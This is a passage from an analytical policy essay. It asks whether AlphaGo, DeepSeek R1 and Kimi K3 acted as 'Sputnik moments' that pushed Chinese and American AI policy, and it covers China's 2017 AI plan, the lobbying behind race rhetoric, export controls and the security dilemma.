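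As late as 2014, according to Quartz, the usual forecast was that a program would need another decade to beat a top Go professional in an even game, because the best programs could beat professionals only with a head start of several stones. Neural networks had become good at recognising images only a couple of years before, and few people had foreseen how well the same method would work for Go.

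Deep learning, the general method behind AlphaGo, can also recognise faces, transcribe speech and assess loans. It linked a game to commercial and military uses, much as Sputnik's rocket linked a satellite to missiles. But China's experts did not think that AlphaGo was close to general intelligence. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, reviewed the field in late 2016, after the Seoul match. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2016) noted that the result had shocked much of the media, but thought a machine unlikely to surpass human general intelligence in the next 60 years. In a 2018 lecture to senior Chinese legislators, which DigiChina translated as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, Tan (2018) used AlphaGo as an example of specialised AI, which does one well-defined task. These experts saw AI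 as an industry to build and had little reason to think AlphaGo itself was dangerous.

### South Korea's AI fund

South Korea responded first. On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee Sedol's last game, its government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won (about $860 million) on AI over five years and set up a research institute with Samsung, LG, Hyundai and other large companies. President Park Geun-hye said that the country was lucky in a way, because it had learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late.

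AlphaGo's part in South Korea's decision is easier to see than its part in China's, because South Korea's president cited the match herself. It was also held in Seoul, and the loser was a national hero. But a five-year research programme can't be designed in two days, so officials were probably drawing on plans they already had. The match could still have affected the size of the funding, the date of the announcement and how much attention it received.

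South Korea was also an ally of the United States and Britain, where AlphaGo's owner and developer were based, so it had no military reason to fear them. The prospect of losing an industry can apparently shock a government into spending, even if it does not regard its competitor as an enemy.

### What the 2017 AI plan contains

The State Council completed its plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) makes the whole text available in English. The plan opens with a mixed account of China's position. The country ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents and led in recognising speech and images, according to the State Council, but it lacked major original results in theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan then sets targets in three steps:

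| Year | Position China should reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan (about $23 billion) | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150 billion) |
| 2025 | Leading the world in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan ($60 billion) | Over 5 trillion yuan ($750 billion) |
| 2030 | "The world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan ($1.5 trillion) |

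These sums are targets for the size of the industry, not promises of public money, and the plan has no overall budget. The state is to guide investment, while companies, banks and venture funds supply much of the capital. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report for a research centre at Oxford, Ding (2018) compared the first target with a market researcher's estimate for 2017 and found that the core industry would have to grow tenfold in three years to meet it.

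MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*, a report from Wuzhen, states that the government had pledged to invest about $15 billion in AI by 2018. That is roughly 100 billion yuan, about the size of the market that an official 2016 programme had set as a goal, so the figure may well be a sales target, not a government budget.

The research section covers chips, language processing, robots, driverless vehicles, virtual reality and computing modelled on the brain, as well as the techniques in AlphaGo. Other sections deal with farming, hospitals, courts, schools and care for the elderly. Rogier Creemers, one of the translators, called the plan "a Santa's list" and contrasted it with the Apollo programme, which had one simple goal. In *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), he also warned against dismissing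 it as paperwork, because officials put real political capital into such a document and considerable resources would follow.

The plan has a section on "military-civilian integration", which means sharing research, people and facilities between civilian and defence organisations. Under the plan, AI is to support command and decision-making, "military deduction" (apparently war-gaming) and defence equipment. The New York Times reported on the day of the plan's release that China wanted to put AI into guided missiles, but the plan does not mention missiles. Three military bodies took part in carrying it out.

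In its AI plan, the State Council wanted to use AI for video analysis, biometric identification, police equipment, criminal investigation and counter-terrorism, as well as for food safety and earthquake warnings. According to the plan, AI can also promptly detect changes in people's "group cognition" and psychology, and so play an irreplaceable part in maintaining social stability. The State Council also wanted a new social credit system combining AI with blockchain.

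**Safety, ethics and law.** The usual story of a race leaves this part out. In the opening pages the State Council warns that AI may disrupt employment, violate privacy and create problems for governments and international relations. It asks for development that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". A later chapter assigns several tasks:

- Lawyers and officials are to work out civil and criminal liability for what AI does, and a way to trace who is responsible.
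- Developers are to have an ethical code, and researchers are to assess possible harms.
- Supervisors are to cover the whole process, from the design of an algorithm to the use of a product.
- China is to work with other countries on shared problems, including "robot alienation", which seems to mean robots that escape their intended purpose.

The plan also set dates for these tasks. The first ethical norms and rules were due by 2020 in some areas, followed by initial laws and a capacity to assess and control AI security by 2025. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, writing with Creemers, called the attention to regulation and ethics "uncommonly foresighted". The restraint is still modest. The relevant chapter is about rules that "promote the development of AI", and the plan does not commit China to forgo building any technology.

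### Work that began before the match

Ding lists as a myth the idea that the 2017 plan was the start of China's AI planning. In his view it formalised work that companies, ministries and local governments had already begun, and signalled that it now had national priority. The dates support him:

| Date | Go matches | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | The head of Baidu proposes a state-funded "China Brain" |
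| July 2015 | | The State Council's Internet Plus plan includes AI |
| October 2015 | Fan Hui loses 5–0 | |
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol loses 4–1 | |
| May 2016 | | Chinese ministries issue a three-year AI programme |
| By July 2016 | | Central authorities approve drafting of a national AI plan |
| Summer 2016 | | China lists 15 science megaprojects, none of them for AI |
| October 2016 | | The Obama administration publishes two AI reports |
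| February 2017 | | "AI 2.0" becomes the sixteenth megaproject, on Ding's dating |
| May 2017 | Ke Jie loses 3–0 | |
| July 2017 | | The State Council issues the 2017 AI plan |

Companies had started first. Baidu, the Chinese search company, opened a deep-learning institute in 2013 and an AI laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2014. In 2015 Baidu's head, Robin Li, used his seat on a national advisory body to propose the China Brain, a large state investment in AI that he was willing to let the military help fund. Elsa Kania, another of the plan's translators, wrote in The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) that the eventual plan resembled his proposal, "coincidentally (or perhaps not)".

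The boom in Chinese AI startups and investment also began before the match. According to Ding, more AI companies started up in China in 2014–2016, and attracted more money, than in all earlier years combined, though some of that growth came after March 2016.

Internet Plus, a government plan to spread the internet through Chinese industry, had a section on AI that called for new services and "backbone" AI companies. The three-year programme of May 2016 was meant to carry out that section. It appeared about ten weeks after Lee Sedol's defeat, but officials had probably started on it before AlphaGo came to Seoul, since four agencies had to agree on it and Internet Plus dated from 2015. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) argues that the government was still "riding a wave" of private development even after the 2017 plan. When the science ministry named a "national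 team" of four companies later in 2017, it assigned each company a field it was already working in: driverless cars for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech recognition for iFlytek.

Pan's proposal for "AI 2.0" is harder to date. He used the name for a new stage of AI that would draw on big data, sensors and the internet. Kania reports that the national plan built on earlier research into AI strategy that Pan had led. But Pan published his article after the Seoul match and mentions the match in it. He does not say when the Academy of Engineering began its work, so the article cannot prove that the idea came before the match.

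It does help explain the plan's contents. Pan recommended five directions for research: intelligence based on big data, crowds of people working together online, the combination of text with images and sound, cooperation between people and machines, and autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles. The same five head the plan's list of theories and technologies in which China was to make important progress by 2020, although the translation has "swarm" instead of "crowd". Pan gives AlphaGo as one example under the first heading. Reinforcement learning, the technique that let AlphaGo improve by playing itself, seems to appear in the plan only in a list of machine-learning topics, translated as "deep intensive learning". AlphaGo itself is never mentioned. That is only weak evidence against its influence, because a Chinese state plan would be unlikely to publicize a defeat by Google, but it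 does suggest that the plan was not meant to produce a Chinese version of AlphaGo.

The science ministry had its own reasons to want a plan. Triolo and Webster describe it as a waning ministry that used AI to stay relevant, and point out that the plan links AI to virtually every other notable science programme. The plan also placed a new office inside the ministry to run the effort.

### The case that AlphaGo caused the plan

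On the day the plan came out, the New York Times published *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030*. In it, two unnamed professors who had consulted with the government on AI said that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound impact on Chinese politicians. They described AlphaGo's victories as a sort of Sputnik moment that had opened the way for new funding. The professors were in a position to know what officials were saying, and their agreement makes the account more credible. But scholars in the field also stood to gain from the new funding, and neither professor gave an example of an official who changed his mind.

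Much of the later evidence comes from this same report, and so rests on the same two professors. Quartz repeated the report within days. The Verge's *China and the US are battling* (2017) repeated it in August and added that the professors had helped to shape the plan. Ding cites it when he calls the Lee Sedol match "one turning point" in China's view of AI.

The claim also grew stronger as others repeated it. The professors had spoken only of politicians in general. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, summarises Kai-Fu Lee's book as saying that China's push began with President Xi Jinping's "personal reaction" to the champion's defeat, after which he declared that China had to lead and set the targets himself. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) dates the top leadership's close attention to AI to 2017, not the spring of 2016. AlphaGo may have impressed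 Xi, but nobody has published good evidence that it did.

Kai-Fu Lee writes more about the technology industry than about the government. From his office in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, he watched founders rebrand their companies to attract AI money. He reports that Chinese investors supplied 48 per cent of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, more than American investors did. He presents this as a response to the government's plan, but the plan appeared only in July, when the boom was already under way, so it can explain at most part of that year's total.

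Kania makes the most careful case that AlphaGo influenced China's AI plan. She writes that it catalysed the decision to draft the plan "in part", and that the authorities had approved the drafting by July 2016, four months after Lee Sedol lost and ten months before Ke Jie did. This timing is consistent with the Seoul match prompting the government to act, and rules out Ke Jie's defeat as the trigger. Mozur and Markoff (2017), in *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?*, also reported on the day of Ke's last game that Beijing was already preparing a multibillion-dollar AI programme, and the plan was complete six weeks later.

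In the summer after the Seoul match, the government chose 15 megaprojects, large research programmes with substantial funding that run to 2030, and none was specifically for AI. AI 2.0 joined the list only in February 2017, according to Ding, or in May, according to Kania, who may be giving the date of the public announcement. MIT Technology Review's report from Wuzhen, written a week after the match there, also puts the decision "earlier this year". This timing fits poorly with the two professors' account, which Ding takes to mean that officials reconsidered their strategy immediately after the Seoul match. Perhaps the new AI plan was moving through a different part of the government while the list was being settled. But if the Seoul match had shaken the leadership as the professors say, one would expect AI to have been on the list.

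### The American reports as a rival cause

In October 2016 the Obama administration published two reports, on preparing for AI and on research strategy, and in December a third on jobs and the economy. *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) describes the Chinese plan as a heartfelt compliment to those reports, because it imitates them. Metz (2018), in *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*, also suggested that the American plans prompted China's strategy.

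The reports came out about three months after Beijing approved the drafting, so they cannot have caused that decision. But in May 2016 the White House had announced public workshops on AI, so Chinese officials could have known that an American policy was coming. The reports also appeared nine months before China finished its plan, which left its drafters plenty of time to borrow from them. Ding finds evidence that Chinese decision-makers used American strategy in particular as a reference point.

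The text of China's AI plan suggests that it was a response to other governments' plans more than to AlphaGo. In the opening section, the State Council warns that the major developed countries are treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and national security, and are issuing more and more plans for it. Tan told the legislators this in nearly the same words in 2018. Officials who write plans may worry more about a rival government's plan than a rival company's program, because the plan shows that the other state intends to spend money and organise, while a match shows only what one company can do.

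The two causes could have worked together. AlphaGo gave Chinese politicians a vivid reason to listen to scientists who had been asking for money, and the American reports then gave the drafters a model and a deadline. This is roughly Kania's account, in which AlphaGo was a further sign, alongside the American plans, that the United States was advancing in technologies that could put China at a disadvantage.

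### How much AlphaGo probably changed

China would probably have had a national AI plan by about 2018 even without AlphaGo. Its government had promoted the "internet of things" in 2008 and big data in 2013 without a comparable shock, and had already included AI in its Internet Plus policy in 2015. AlphaGo most likely affected when the plan came out and how high in government it was issued. The AI programme of May 2016 came from ministries and ran for three years, while the 2017 plan came from the State Council, ran to 2030, and set the goal of leading the world.

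The shock may also have helped the plan to last. New America notes that earlier drives for big data and the internet of things seemed to lose momentum among regulators. This time the science ministry set up an office with 15 other agencies, Pan became head of an advisory committee, and the industry ministry issued a more detailed programme within five months. Beijing planned an AI park costing 13.8 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion), and Hangzhou created one with a fund of 10 billion yuan. By early 2018, as many as 19 cities and provinces may have been developing AI policies. New America also reports that two AI books were visible on Xi's shelves in his 2018 New Year video. AlphaGo does not account for all of this, because AI was also making money and companies were already using it, which may have been reason enough for local officials to support it.

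People usually make three claims about a Sputnik moment, and for AlphaGo the claims about surprise and lag are better supported than the one about cause. AlphaGo's win came about ten years earlier than forecast. China's lag was real by most measures, unlike much of the missile gap. Ding's index of each country's share of the world's AI potential, based on chips, data, research and companies, gave China 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33, though he warned that the figures were a first estimate. China was ahead only in access to data.

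### A useful phrase

Bingchun Meng, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, studied how people in China talk about AI, using policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang. Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, argues that international investors and a state that sees development as its main task have come to use similar language. What happens in practice is less uniform and depends on state policy, the economics of digital technology and the people involved.

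Her finding helps explain why the AlphaGo story spread so easily on such thin evidence. The story gave investors a reason to expect a state-backed boom, scientists an argument for funding, and officials a way to make an industrial policy a matter of national pride. It also suited American writers who wanted their own government to spend more, because it portrayed China as newly aware of AI's importance.

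## Can one country's response become its rival's next shock?

China's 2017 AI plan was probably in part a response to American policy reports. Americans in turn took the plan as a threat, even though it was only a statement of intent and Beijing had not demonstrated a new machine. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and CSIS put the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and expected a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

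### An argument for spending and against rules

Some of the people who repeated the warning had something to gain from it. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, and the Manhattan Project was the American crash programme that built the atomic bomb. According to Transformer, citing the New Yorker, one official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

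In April 2018 Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, appeared before the Senate after a scandal over users' data. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, and said that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let them pull ahead. A press photographer captured his private notes, which AI Now Institute's *US China AI Race* quotes. If a senator proposed breaking up Facebook, he was to say that this "strengthens Chinese companies".

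Defence firms used the same argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI systems, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, well short of that. Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion over roughly the same years. Fear of China probably helped, but it's hard to say how much, because ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would have given any defence ministry a reason to spend more.

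In 2024 opponents used the argument against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website with a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

The most consequential American measure came in October 2022, when the Biden administration limited sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer traces the policy partly to officials and researchers who believed that the first country to build AGI could gain a lasting advantage. Other motives mattered too, including the military uses of ordinary computing. In the Brookings discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a speaker named Edelman doubted that rivalry with China drives most American policy. He thought people give it too much weight because it is a simple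 explanation.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. The model beat o1, a leading OpenAI model, on three standard tests of mathematics and programming, and Engelsberg Ideas puts the cost of using it at about one twenty-seventh of o1's. DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia's H800, a chip Nvidia had made less powerful to sell it legally in China. A Chinese company had therefore come close to the best American models despite export controls meant to prevent that.

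R1 did worse in private trials on practical tasks than in the published tests, and DeepSeek's servers could not keep up with demand. But on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, because traders feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Engelsberg Ideas suggested that such models might instead increase demand for chips, citing the economist William Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal.

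Trump called DeepSeek's model a "wake-up call" (Brown, *China's DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms*). Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put the country in front, according to *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026).

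People often list the large American measures of early 2025 as responses to DeepSeek. The dates rule most of them out:

| Date | Measure | Part that R1 could have played |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chip sales to China | None |
| November 2024 | A congressional commission proposes a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI | None |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order on AI safety | None, since R1 came out the same day |
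| Trump's first week | Trump announces Stargate, a data-centre project of up to $500 billion | Almost certainly none |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs an order on American leadership in AI | Probably none |
| May 2025 | The House passes a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which does not become law | Perhaps an argument for it |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Perhaps some influence on its contents |

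Stargate is the easiest to mistake for a response to R1. OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank could not have arranged a project of that size in a few days, and Trump announced it before the stock market reacted to R1. The Action Plan came six months after R1, but Trump had already called for it in the January order.

R1 mostly gave officials a new justification for decisions they had already made. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said it showed that Trump "was right to rescind" Biden's order. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the government its suggestions for the Action Plan. The submission mentioned China more than 30 times, and OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster and to relax copyright limits on training data.

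Officials drew opposite lessons about chips. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing products to get around the controls, and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip than the H800. That outcome would have been unlikely if the shock had pointed clearly to one policy.

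### Kimi K3 in July 2026

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns in training. Moonshot released it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Demand was so heavy that the company stopped taking new subscribers within two days. *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* (Liu, CNN, 2026) describes the model as matching, and sometimes beating, the most advanced American models. But Moonshot admitted that it still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to Gizmodo's *China Just Dropped Another Bomb on America's Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

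American officials responded mainly with threats against Chinese companies. Thorbecke reports in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI* that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said sanctions were "on the table", as was the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that American companies need a licence to supply. He accused Chinese firms of stealing through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Moonshot denied it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had broken export controls by using Nvidia chips.

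In 1957 the United States had no way to slow the Soviet rocket programme, so its politicians could only argue about their own programme. AI developers depend on chips designed in the United States, so Washington can now respond to a capability shock by holding its rival back as well as by trying to catch up.

Americans who disliked regulation also used K3 to argue their case. Sacks, who had left the White House in March, complained that politicians were banning data centres, adding state rules and pressing for federal agencies that could license the most advanced models, according to Mediafax's *Kimi K3, noul model AI al chinezilor, zguduie piața*, a Romanian report based on Le Figaro. The White House had set up what amounts to licensing after the warning shot of Anthropic's Mythos, and within months K3 had given opponents of that restraint a new argument. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights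 China’s burgeoning AI efforts* cites a columnist who thought China's advances could be a "gift" to American AI firms for this reason.

Officials also considered discouraging the use of Chinese models without banning them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that agencies could issue guidance creating fear, uncertainty and doubt about them. Global Times' *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* quotes this as proof of an American campaign. The newspaper is state-run and has an obvious interest in the subject, but Ball's post was public. Officials also fear that Chinese models contain hidden "backdoors" for stealing users' information, though Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that nobody has produced solid evidence for this. Thorbecke thought the more important reaction came from Silicon Valley, where companies were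 admitting that the United States had fallen behind in open models.

### Who tells the story of a race

Two studies from 2026 examine the talk itself. Liu and Widder compared four sets of texts from the months after R1's release: American government documents, Chinese state media, and discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They found that each group described the Nvidia chips behind R1 differently:

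| | Official texts | Online public |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A chokepoint that leaks | A reason to worry about Nvidia's share price |
| China | A blockade that failed | A sign that China still depends on Nvidia's software |

Their main claim is that physical investment and talk of a race reinforce each other. Officials invoke the race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, and later cite the results as proof that the race exists. Their best example is the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia made in response to American controls. A Chinese company did well with it, and American officials used that success to call for more controls. R1 suggested that a company could compete with far less computing power than people had assumed, yet neither government gave up its belief in scale. American officials cited R1 to argue for more energy and faster building.

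This method can show how people describe events, but it can't show that a description caused a budget decision. Reddit and Zhihu users are also a poor sample of either country's public. Liu and Widder go too far when they say that the race isn't a fact that commentators describe, because some of what commentators describe, such as test scores, exists whether or not anybody calls it a race.

In *When the Chips Are Down*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors ask who benefits from the story and trace how the technology industry has used it to promote export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. A Transformer article by one of the four, largely based on the paper, describes two groups of promoters. Under Biden, Schmidt, Anthropic and several research centres wanted to deny China advanced chips before anyone built AGI. Under Trump, the influential group has included Andreessen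 Horowitz and others close to the White House, who want fewer rules, while Nvidia and many large companies oppose tighter export controls. Both groups say that America must win, but they disagree about whether to sell China the chips.

The study is good evidence of who made the argument and what they stood to gain, but it can't show what officials would have done without the lobbying. Transformer discloses that its main funder supported two of the research centres in the first group. The article criticises that group too, so the funding doesn't seem to have softened it.

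Companies are probably not the only source of the story. In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks (2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature and concluded that state actors and policy commentators largely drive the narrative, because they see AI's military uses as vital to national security. Companies may have found an existing fear and paid to spread it. The political fund Leading the Future, which an OpenAI co-founder and Andreessen Horowitz launched in August 2025, raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that might help China. According to a Wired investigation, cited approvingly in People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*, a linked group's marketers offered influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video, some of them to warn about Chinese AI.

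### When the alarm is justified

A claim can be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it. During the missile gap, nobody in Washington could count the Soviet missiles, but outsiders can check claims about Chinese AI by downloading an open-weight model and running the same tests on it as on an American one.

Those tests show real gains. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) judged that Chinese models were closing the gap and that China would probably remain at least a close second. K3 fits that forecast. An American official who worried about Chinese AI in July 2026 had much better evidence than a senator who worried about Soviet missiles in 1958.

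But the United States can still be ahead while the gap is closing, and public tests can overstate a model's ability, as private trials of R1 suggested. If the accusations of distillation are true, Chinese companies have been learning from models that Americans had already built, which would make it harder for them to take the lead than to follow closely.

Abiri, who opposes deregulation, concludes instead from the same numbers that a country gains little by giving up safety rules if a rival can erase its lead within months. This is a strong objection to giving up rules that prevent serious accidents. It's weaker if even a few months' lead would be decisive, as people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly believe.

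### Is China running a different race?

A more basic objection is that Washington has misunderstood what China is trying to do. China's "AI+" plan, announced in August 2025, aims to spread AI through the economy. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, Gong Ke, a Chinese specialist in AI strategy, points out that the plan mentions neither AGI nor chips. Its main target is for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Transformer adds that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to gather computing power in one place, which a state AGI project would require. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.

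American AI funding also appears to be larger than Chinese funding. RAND mentions an $8.2 billion Chinese state fund for AI start-ups and up to $500 billion for Stargate, though Stargate is private and its sponsors may never spend the full sum. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

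On this view, Americans who fear losing a race to AGI are worried about the wrong race. China could gain more from AI even without building AGI first, because its factories, hospitals and shops would use AI more. The Trump administration has partly accepted this. Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is a race for customers. This criticism therefore applies better to the Biden-era strategy and to the commission that wanted a new Manhattan Project.

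There are reasons to doubt the argument. A published plan is weak evidence of what a government wants, and Gong himself said that Beijing understands the importance of AGI and chips. Low spending may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition. Moonshot's president said on the same Davos panel that her company had built a comparable model with 1 per cent of the resources of leading laboratories because it couldn't afford to "just scale up the compute". Six months later it released K3, which is hard to describe as a bid for wider adoption alone. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China's government is probably pursuing mainly adoption while some of the country's companies pursue the frontier, and an American watching those companies will probably see a race.

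Adoption can also be dangerous. RAND says that Chinese leaders want AI to strengthen the armed forces as well as the economy, and a country that uses AI widely will find it easier to use in weapons. In their 2026 threat assessment, American intelligence agencies also treated the scale of China's AI deployment as a potential threat in itself.

American alarm can also change what China does. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but warn that the United States could provoke such a race. A few signs suggest how this might happen. The 2025 US AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". At a meeting in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant told the American researcher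 Samm Sacks that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who felt forced into the race, gave another reason for staying at the company. Zhang quotes him saying that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. American companies had spent years giving Washington similar warnings about China. Liu doesn't speak for Beijing, but Zhang found that readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him.

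## Why did these demonstrations speed rivals up?

Sputnik and AlphaGo harmed nobody, and officials in both countries had begun work on the technology before the event. The possible reasons they sped up are proof that the feat was possible, evidence that they were behind a particular rival, danger in falling behind, injured pride, a feasible response, proposals already written, and secrecy that let people assume the worst. Several of these could have worked at once. A factor that was missing in either country can't be necessary for a race, but it may have made the response larger where it was present.

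### Proof that it could be done

An official who pays for an unproven technology may get nothing for the money. That risk falls once somebody else has made the technology work, and the official can move on from whether it will work to how soon they can have it.

American engineers learned little from Sputnik about what was possible. Von Braun's team already knew that it could launch a satellite, because in September 1956 it had to put sand in a rocket to keep it out of orbit. Specialists learned more from AlphaGo, which beat a top player about ten years earlier than usually forecast. DeepMind also published its method, so others could copy it. By March 2017, a Go program from the Chinese company Tencent had won a computer tournament in Japan.

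China's 2017 AI plan contains almost nothing about AlphaGo's technique, and investors had other proof that AI worked. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, trace the influx of researchers and capital around 2016 to a breakthrough in computer vision between 2010 and 2012. If they are right, much of the money would have reached Chinese AI without a Go match. Their dating is rough, since it comes from one sentence in a review of the whole field, but it fits the growth in Chinese AI companies that began before AlphaGo's match in Seoul.

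### Evidence of being behind

Allen argued in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) that Sputnik scared the United States into action because Americans learned from it both that they were behind in rocketry and that rocketry was critical. He thought China had learned the same two things about AI from Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo. Allen was a defence researcher asking for more American funding, which gave him a reason to press the comparison. Still, his argument helps explain why governments often trail in a technology for years without reacting, since they may not realise they are behind or may not think the technology is critical.

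Both conditions held in the United States and China. The lag did not have to be real. China did trail in AI research and chips, but the Soviet missile lead that most worried American politicians did not exist. The rival did not have to be an enemy either, as South Korea's AI fund shows. Some countries have known they were behind in something prominent and let the matter drop, as the Soviet Union did after the Moon landing, and such cases count against this explanation.

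### The danger of lagging

Most people who wanted to speed up feared what a rival would do with the technology, and few feared the technology itself. American senators feared Soviet missiles but found American ones reassuring, so building more American missiles seemed like the solution.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explains when this kind of fear leads states to arm. He illustrates the security dilemma with the British navy, which had to be large to keep the shipping lanes open but could then raid any coast. He argues that the dilemma is driven most strongly by the fear of being exploited, meaning the harm a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. If that harm would be small, a government can wait and see what the other side does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of upheavals on the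 Continent because it was an island, while Austria had strong powers all round it and wanted to step in early. Leaders also act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are.

Jervis mentions the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters answered that if the Russians got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

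Americans had much the same disagreement in 1957, less about the satellite itself than about how harmful it would be to come second. Eisenhower relied on his bombers and felt that he had time, while the Gaither committee thought the bombers would soon be vulnerable.

Chinese officials had less reason to panic than American officials had after Sputnik, because AlphaGo did not raise fears of an attack. The State Council saw lagging behind the major developed countries as a danger, but a slow one. Fear of a rival's lead was a cause in both countries, but far more urgent in the United States. This explanation would be in doubt if officials had thought the technology itself dangerous and sped up regardless. The passage on "robot alienation" in the 2017 AI plan is slight evidence that they did, but the plan left the problem to later rules.

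Jervis adds that the dilemma is milder when defenders have the advantage and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Montgomery (2006) sets stricter conditions in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, arguing that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only if offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. Eisenhower had tried to separate the satellite from military missiles by giving it its own rocket, but Khrushchev used the resulting delay to cast doubt on American missiles.

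Deep learning is even harder to separate into peaceful and military kinds. Allen pointed out that teenagers used facial recognition to send each other funny pictures on Snapchat, while police in Shenzhen used it to shame jaywalkers on public screens. He wrote that in China the same test site might host a luxury self-driving car one week and a self-driving tank the next.

People who fear lagging may also overlook mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if Britain built alone, Russia built alone or both built. Building seemed best, because Britain would be no worse off if both built but much worse off if only Russia did. The memorandum left out the case in which neither built. American and Chinese officials came close to the same omission. Arthur Larson asked Eisenhower which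 breakthrough to win next, and the State Council set out how to lead the world by 2030. Eisenhower did propose to the Soviet premier in January 1958 that both countries keep outer space for peaceful purposes, but nothing came of it.

### Humiliation and status

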